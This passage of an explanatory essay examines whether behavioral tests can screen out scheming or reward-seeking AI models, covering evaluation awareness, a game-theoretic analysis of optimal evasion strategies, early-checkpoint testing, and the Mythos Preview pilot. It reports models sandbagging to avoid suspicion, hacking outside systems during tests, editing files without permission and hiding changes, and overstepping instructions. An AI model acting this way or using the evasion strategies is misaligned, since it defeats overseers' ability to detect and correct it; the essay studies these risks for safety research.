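The cue can also be the test itself, if the model can recognize that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. OpenAI says this ability has already influenced the results of behavioral alignment tests, and cites work on o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mallen thinks developers may have caused some of this themselves. If they repeatedly find faults and train the model on situations that closely resemble their tests, it may learn to behave well in tests or to recognize them. Mallen thinks this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

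Recognizing a test is a problem only if the model behaves differently as a result. An aligned model that recognizes a test will do what it would have done anyway. Schemers aren't the only models that may behave differently. A reward-seeker that detects signs of a grader will do what it expects the grader to reward, and a model trained on thousands of test-like examples may just have better habits in situations that resemble them.

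Some evidence of this appears in what models write before they answer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model, about to begin alignment training, that responded to almost any mention of reward with very long speculation about what its environment was really for. It went through several layers of what "they" would want it to think they wanted. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case in which an Anthropic model deliberately underperformed to avoid looking suspicious. If schemers did that, even an imperfect record would not be evidence of honesty.

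A model's awareness of being graded is harder to measure when the model doesn't mention it. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common as training went on. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

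### Reasons to expect few schemers

None of these results shows a model hiding a long-term goal in order to get released, and there are decent arguments that such models are rare. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes some of these arguments in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though the essay is mainly a warning. Hubinger thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned. So far, pretraining has produced models that predict text, with no sign of a coherent agent with its own aims. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and has since lowered that estimate to 1–5%.

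If pretraining rarely produces anything like scheming, reinforcement learning has few instances of it to reinforce. In the Price equation, a trait that appears in none of the model's responses has no covariance with reward and can't spread. The experiment by Soubki and colleagues used 12,800 responses per run, so a trait that appeared once in a million responses would have had only about a 1% chance of appearing in a run. But developers' runs are far larger, and a rare trait that does appear and is rewarded can spread quickly.

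Deceiving people consistently also takes skill. A schemer has to work out which situations are tests. If it mistakes a test for a real opportunity, the developer catches it, and if it mistakes a real opportunity for a test, it gains nothing by scheming. Hubinger says that every misaligned character found so far has been easy to identify, because the models write their intentions in their reasoning or misbehave openly in invented scenarios. Today's schemers, if there are any, are probably well below the 90% line in the earlier table, where more tests help. This argument gets weaker as models improve.

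Most of what models write while they reason is also about the task. Even in tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking in o3, the two checkpoints they examined reasoned explicitly about graders in only 30–32% of the transcripts. But 39–42% of the transcripts ended with an action aimed at the grader, so at least some of those actions must have come without any stated reasoning about graders. A developer therefore can't treat the absence of such reasoning as proof of good intentions.

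Reinforcement learning can spread good traits as well. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes training models at OpenAI by rewarding them for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Scores improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. If those scores reflect real dispositions, a developer can raise the base rate of aligned candidates before it starts choosing. That would help more than almost anything it could do afterwards. But a reward-seeker that knew what such benchmarks measure would also score well on them, so repeating the o3 experiment on these models would be useful.

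Hubinger expects the evidence to become less reassuring. A weak model can imitate a superintelligent AI only poorly, so training currently favors simpler characters, including melodramatic villains from fiction who resort to blackmail. A more capable model could play a much subtler character, which would be harder to spot if it were misaligned. Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world projects, such as running a company for profit, where acquiring money and influence is part of doing the job well. As of that essay, developers had done little of this training, so the good record of current models comes mostly from ones that never went through it.

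## Tests that a model cannot tell from the job

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, a developer could expose it with tests that look exactly like real work. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyzes how well this should work against a misaligned agent that uses the best strategy it can.

### A game with two kinds of agent

Their game has one job, which an agent can do well or badly. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and only the agent knows which. The developer can't restrict the agent once it has the job or punish it afterwards. It can only test the agent and then deploy or reject it.

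| Outcome | Developer | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rejects the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent does the job well | G | G | −1 |
| The agent does the job badly | −1 | −1 | R |

G is the developer's gain from good work divided by the harm from bad work. If good work earns $100,000 and bad work costs $1 million, G is 0.1. R is the misaligned agent's gain from acting badly divided by its loss from doing the job properly. The −1 in the last column means that this agent would rather lose the job than do it honestly, a deliberately harsh assumption.

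A misaligned agent that can recognize tests will behave well in all of them and badly on the job. Aligned agents also behave well in tests, so the results are the same for both types and useless for choosing between them.

Now suppose the tests look just like the job and the agent remembers nothing from one occasion to the next. A person would normally remember earlier tests, but a developer can start a fresh copy of a model for each one. The agent knows the rules but not whether this is the first test, the fifth test or the real job, so it can't plan to behave well in all five tests and then misbehave on the job. It can only choose a probability of behaving well, p, which applies on every occasion.

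### What the misaligned agent should do

Suppose the developer deploys the agent only after N clean tests. The misaligned agent passes them all with probability pᴺ. On the job it then acts badly with probability 1 − p, gaining R, and well with probability p, losing 1. Its expected gain is

pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p]

If p is 1, the agent always gets the job and always does it honestly, which it hates. If p is 0, it never gets the job. The best choice is in between:

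p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1 and a single test, p is 25%, which is also the agent's chance of passing. With five tests, p rises to 42%, but the agent has to behave on all five, so its chance of passing falls to 1.3%. The table gives the chance of passing for these and other cases.

| Number of tests | R = 1 | R = 9 | R = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 24% | 38% |
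| 10 | 0.04% | 13% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.001% | 14% |

An agent with more to gain is harder to catch, because it will behave well more often for a chance at the job. But p can never exceed R/(R + 1), because the agent would then lose on average by getting the job. Chen and colleagues prove that under this rule each extra test makes a misaligned agent less likely to pass. They show in Proposition 1 that, with enough tests, the developer does almost as well as if it could see which agents were aligned. The formula for p comes from the proof of that proposition.

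This is much better than the earlier result, where schemers always passed and extra tests removed only aligned models. If one candidate in ten is aligned, a model that passes five of these tests has a 90% chance of being aligned when R = 1. When R = 9, a model that passes ten tests has a 45% chance.

Proposition 1 also covers the case where R is greater than 1/G. Demanding a clean record is then the wrong rule, because the developer can benefit from misaligned agents by getting them to behave well most of the time. With R = 9 and G = 1, the developer could run a great many tests and deploy any agent that behaves well in just under 90% of them. Misaligned agents would then behave well about 90% of the time, be deployed almost every time, and be worth about 0.8 to the developer. This lenient rule doesn't help much with catastrophes. If the harm from one bad act is a million times the benefit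 of a good one, R would have to be over a million for the lenient rule to be better.

The calculation assumes that aligned agents never fail, so a single failure proves that an agent is misaligned. But real models make mistakes. If an aligned model behaved well 99% of the time, it would have only a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, compared with 14% for a misaligned agent with R = 99. A clean record would multiply the odds of alignment by less than three.

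### Keeping promises and forgetting tests

So far we have assumed that the developer sticks to the rule it announced. A real developer may change its mind when it sees the results, especially if a model that failed is otherwise very good. Chen and colleagues show that this is mostly not a problem for a strict rule. When R is at most 1/G, failing shows that a model is misaligned, so rejecting it is in the developer's own interest.

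The lenient rule fails unless the developer makes a binding promise to follow it. If the developer would profit from deploying even an agent it knew was misaligned, it would deploy every agent whatever the tests showed. The agents could work this out and would have no reason to behave, so the developer can do no better than if it deployed only the aligned agents. Workers at Kokotajlo's nonprofit had no incentive to behave either, because it hired every applicant regardless of the results.

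The agent's lack of memory matters more. An employer can't make an applicant forget an interview, but it could keep the length of a trial period secret. Suppose it picks a random number from 0 to 99 and gives the applicant the job after that many clean tests. With R = 1, for instance, a misaligned applicant who can't tell which day is real does best by acting badly on the first day, and gets away with it only one time in 100.

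The employer has to commit to this policy. One time in 100, it must give the job to someone it hasn't tested at all, and it won't want to if it expects most applicants to be dishonest. Chen and colleagues prove that if the employer can't bind itself and the applicant remembers the earlier tests, the employer does no better by testing than by deciding from the base rate alone. AI developers have an advantage over employers because they can run fresh copies of a model, which don't remember earlier tests. This advantage doesn't depend on having many candidates.

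Developers may be losing some of that advantage, because models increasingly keep notes from one session to the next. Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes an exercise in which staff trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed the harmful behavior, though the audits had caught the misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Its monitoring of models in use did detect the behavior.

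### Clues that give a test away

No developer can make its tests perfectly realistic, so Chen and colleagues also consider an agent that gets imperfect clues about whether it is in a test or on the job. They prove that, with enough tests, the developer can still screen as accurately as it likes, provided that every clue the agent might see on the job also appears in tests at some minimum rate. The agent must sometimes act badly after at least one kind of clue, because otherwise it gains nothing from the job. If the developer runs enough tests, that clue will appear in some of them, and the agent will reveal itself by acting badly.

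"Enough" may be a very large number. Suppose that on every occasion the agent gets an independent clue about whether it is in a test, and R = 1. The formulas give these chances that a misaligned agent passes every test:

| Number of tests | No clue | Clue is right 90% of the time | Clue is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 12% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.1% | 37% |
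| 500 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 3% |

If the agent has a clue that is right 90% of the time and faces no more than 20 tests, its best strategy is to behave whenever the clue points to a test and misbehave whenever it points to the job. The developer then catches the agent only when the clue is wrong. With a clue that is right 99% of the time, this strategy remains the best for up to about 200 tests.

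It is hard to say which column describes current models. Anthropic found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. But a model that was equally suspicious in 29% of its real work could not use that suspicion to tell tests from work. To fill in the table, a developer would have to measure how often the model is suspicious in both settings.

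The proof fails if some clue appears only on the job. Let q be the chance that an agent on the job can be certain the job is real. If q is greater than 1/(R + 1), the agent can behave perfectly whenever it is in doubt, pass any number of tests, and act badly only when it is certain. The more a misaligned model stands to gain, the smaller q can be. With R = 1, the agent would need to be certain more than half the times it gets the job. With R = 99, more than one time in 100 is enough, and with R = 1,000,000, about one in a million.

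The difficulty of faking some situations is probably the most serious limit on this approach. A developer can copy an ordinary programming task quite well, but would have far more trouble copying a situation in which the model had gained control of most of a company's computers, because a capable model could check thousands of details that the copy would have to get right. The opportunities with the largest R may also be the hardest to fake.

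### What makes a task testable

Chen and colleagues list three requirements for a task. The developer must be able to simulate it convincingly, the agent's act must have consequences on the job but not in the test, and the developer must be able to tell from the test whether the agent behaved well. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but a plan that takes months to carry out is harder to simulate and to judge. The researchers suspect that the most valuable tasks may often be like this.

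Developers have also had difficulty keeping tests free of real consequences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic mistakenly left internet access enabled on machines used to test its models' hacking skills, and that the models broke into the systems of three organizations. OpenAI's models escaped from a similar test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Using real tools and connections makes a test more realistic, but it also makes a failure more likely to harm someone.

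Anthropic has tried to get some of the realism without the danger. The AI that probes its models can give them real tools on isolated computers, copies of the company's own code, and sessions from actual users. Before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic replayed a week of employees' requests to its coding agents. A replayed request starts as an exact copy of the job, but once the model does something the original agent didn't, the developer has to simulate what happens next.

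The misaligned agent in the game is also impatient, since honest work lowers its payoff. Chen and colleagues consider an agent that would rather do honest work than lose the job, perhaps because staying employed keeps its options open. Suppose it gains 1 from good work and 99 from bad work. If there are at least 98 tests and it has no clues to tell them from the job, its best strategy is to behave well every time, including on the job.

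This is the best possible result for the developer in the game, because even misaligned agents do good work, but it is much less satisfactory for a developer trying to choose an aligned model. Both types pass every test, so the tests don't distinguish between them. The misaligned agent behaves well only while it is unsure whether the job is real, and it will act badly if it ever becomes certain that it is.

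Current models would probably find it difficult to carry out the other strategy, misbehaving at a carefully chosen rate. Anthropic asked several models to take a harmless action at a specific low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do this when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random string, or told them how to generate some. In more realistic conditions, without this help, all the models almost never took the action. Mythos Preview did worse than the two older models even with a random string. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that Mythos Preview was hiding its ability, but couldn't rule this out, so this test has the same weakness as the others.

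### Testing the model before it can hide

A developer can also catch a model that is good at recognizing tests by testing earlier versions of it, from before it had that skill. A co-author on Anthropic's Claude 4 report made this argument to a critic who asked how the company would know if Claude had been faking all along. The team had tested early snapshots as well as the final model. If the final model were deceptive, the co-author thought, the early snapshots would very likely have slipped up somewhere, for instance by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests.

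The difference could be large. Suppose a schemer slips up in 20% of tests halfway through training and in 1% at the end. Twenty independent tests would catch it 99% of the time at the halfway point, but only 18% of the time at the end. (These rates are invented.)

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to act on its goal and its reasoning is too obscure for the developer to work out what it would do in other situations. If it acquires either trait late in training, there may be a period when it already has the goal and the developer can still detect it. Later training could then teach the model to reason silently, or in innocent-sounding language, without changing its goal.

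Charnock and colleagues repeat this argument and add that o3's written reasoning mentioned being in a test more often as the capabilities part of its training went on, with the rate rising from 2% to over 20%. Early versions therefore seem easier to test. This doesn't show that a hidden goal was visible early and disappeared later, and Apollo Research acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if developers wanted them.

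If the argument is right, a developer should not choose a checkpoint just because it has the cleanest record. In a run that produced a schemer, that checkpoint would be one that had learned to hide its scheming. A serious slip by an early checkpoint should therefore count against all the later ones, unless the developer has a good explanation of what changed. Choosing a model from a different run may be safer than choosing a later checkpoint from the same one.

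Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to judge such an explanation. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved earlier versions, and it believes that changes to the training greatly improved the final one. But the record would look similar if the model had only become better at hiding such behavior. The attempts that Anthropic's monitors detected to get around restrictions were never subtle and often failed, which is some reason to believe its account. However, monitors are also more likely to miss subtle attempts.

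Outsiders can't tell from the final model alone how close the repeated fixes came to training on the tests. Apollo suggests that developers log what they saw at each stage and what they changed in response, and share the log with a reviewer who could judge this. Apollo doesn't expect the tests themselves to delay a release, since evaluators can test checkpoints while training continues.

Early checkpoints are easier to catch only if the tests are suitable. Charnock and colleagues mention Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model from Anthropic. It was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but the company's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment.

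### What the Mythos Preview pilot found

A developer can give the model some real work instead of simulating the job. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour review it had introduced for the purpose. The review was fairly thorough for one day. Teams working on alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen kinds of assessment at once, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

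Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. One early version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history. Another was supposed to stop one researcher's evaluation but stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. A third published internal code on a public website. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most concerning behavior, which appeared only in monitored use.

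Anthropic attributes the difference between the model's behavior in testing and on the job to the limits of its testing. The incidents tended to happen in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to reproduce with its automated tester. The worst behavior was also rare, the group of testers was small, and the short deadline encouraged people to look for blatant faults. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The pilot is therefore good evidence that tests can miss bad behavior, but weak evidence that models deceive their testers.

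Rarity alone could explain much of why testing missed this behavior. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. If the true figure were exactly one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Clear cover-ups appeared in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. At one in a million, the developer would need about three million transcripts, but Anthropic's whole assessment generated only tens or hundreds of thousands. A small trial among outside partners also produced no reports of serious incidents, which we would expect if the partners used the model much less.

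In its risk update, Anthropic describes data from real use as "inherently immune" to problems with evaluation awareness, though it adds that ordinary work is less varied and less adversarial than a good test. "Immune" seems too strong. A model can't correctly conclude that real work is fake, but it may still know that the developer is watching and hasn't yet decided on a wider release. It could wait until after that decision to misbehave, as an employee who plans to embezzle might wait until probation ends.

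The same document considers this possibility, describing a model that decides it must not get caught and so does nothing anyone would notice for many months after its release. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, because they would have made mistakes along the way. It gives less weight to earlier models' good record when assessing Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in ability than previous releases.

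A pilot also produces evidence only where someone records it. In March 2026, the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring did not cover work done outside Claude Code and missed calls that agents made to other agents. OpenAI had said that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but its monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

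### Evidence from inside the model

All of these methods depend on the model misbehaving where the developer can see it. A patient, scheming model may not do so, but its internal activity might still show that it had noticed a test or was choosing its words to hide something.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn this activity into readable text. One copy of the model writes a description of a pattern of activity, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the original pattern. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

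The training directly rewards descriptions only for being useful to the second copy, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and the agents did better with the descriptions than without them.

In the Mythos Preview incidents, internal activity linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion appeared while the model hid what it had done, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Such evidence helps explain an incident, but Anthropic already knew which transcripts to examine. Finding one case of concealment among millions of ordinary sessions is much harder when no bad act shows where to look.

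Developers can also use their access to a model's internals to make tests more like the game with no clues. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested, then ran its tests again. Mythos Preview became somewhat more likely to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. These results are mildly reassuring, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaves badly only in situations it classifies as real, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

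Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access too, since a capable model that recognizes their tests could otherwise look harmless. The need is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read models' internal activity.

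Even a fairly unreliable tool of this kind could be valuable as a supplement to behavioral tests. In the earlier pool of 1,000 candidates, 35 aligned models and 50 schemers were left after ten behavioral tests. An eleventh test of the same kind would remove a few more aligned models and no schemers, so 39% of the remaining models would be aligned. Suppose the developer instead used an internal test that flagged half of the schemers and wrongly flagged 10% of the aligned models. The aligned share would rise to 56%, and if the test flagged 80% of the schemers, to 76%. (These detection rates are assumed.)
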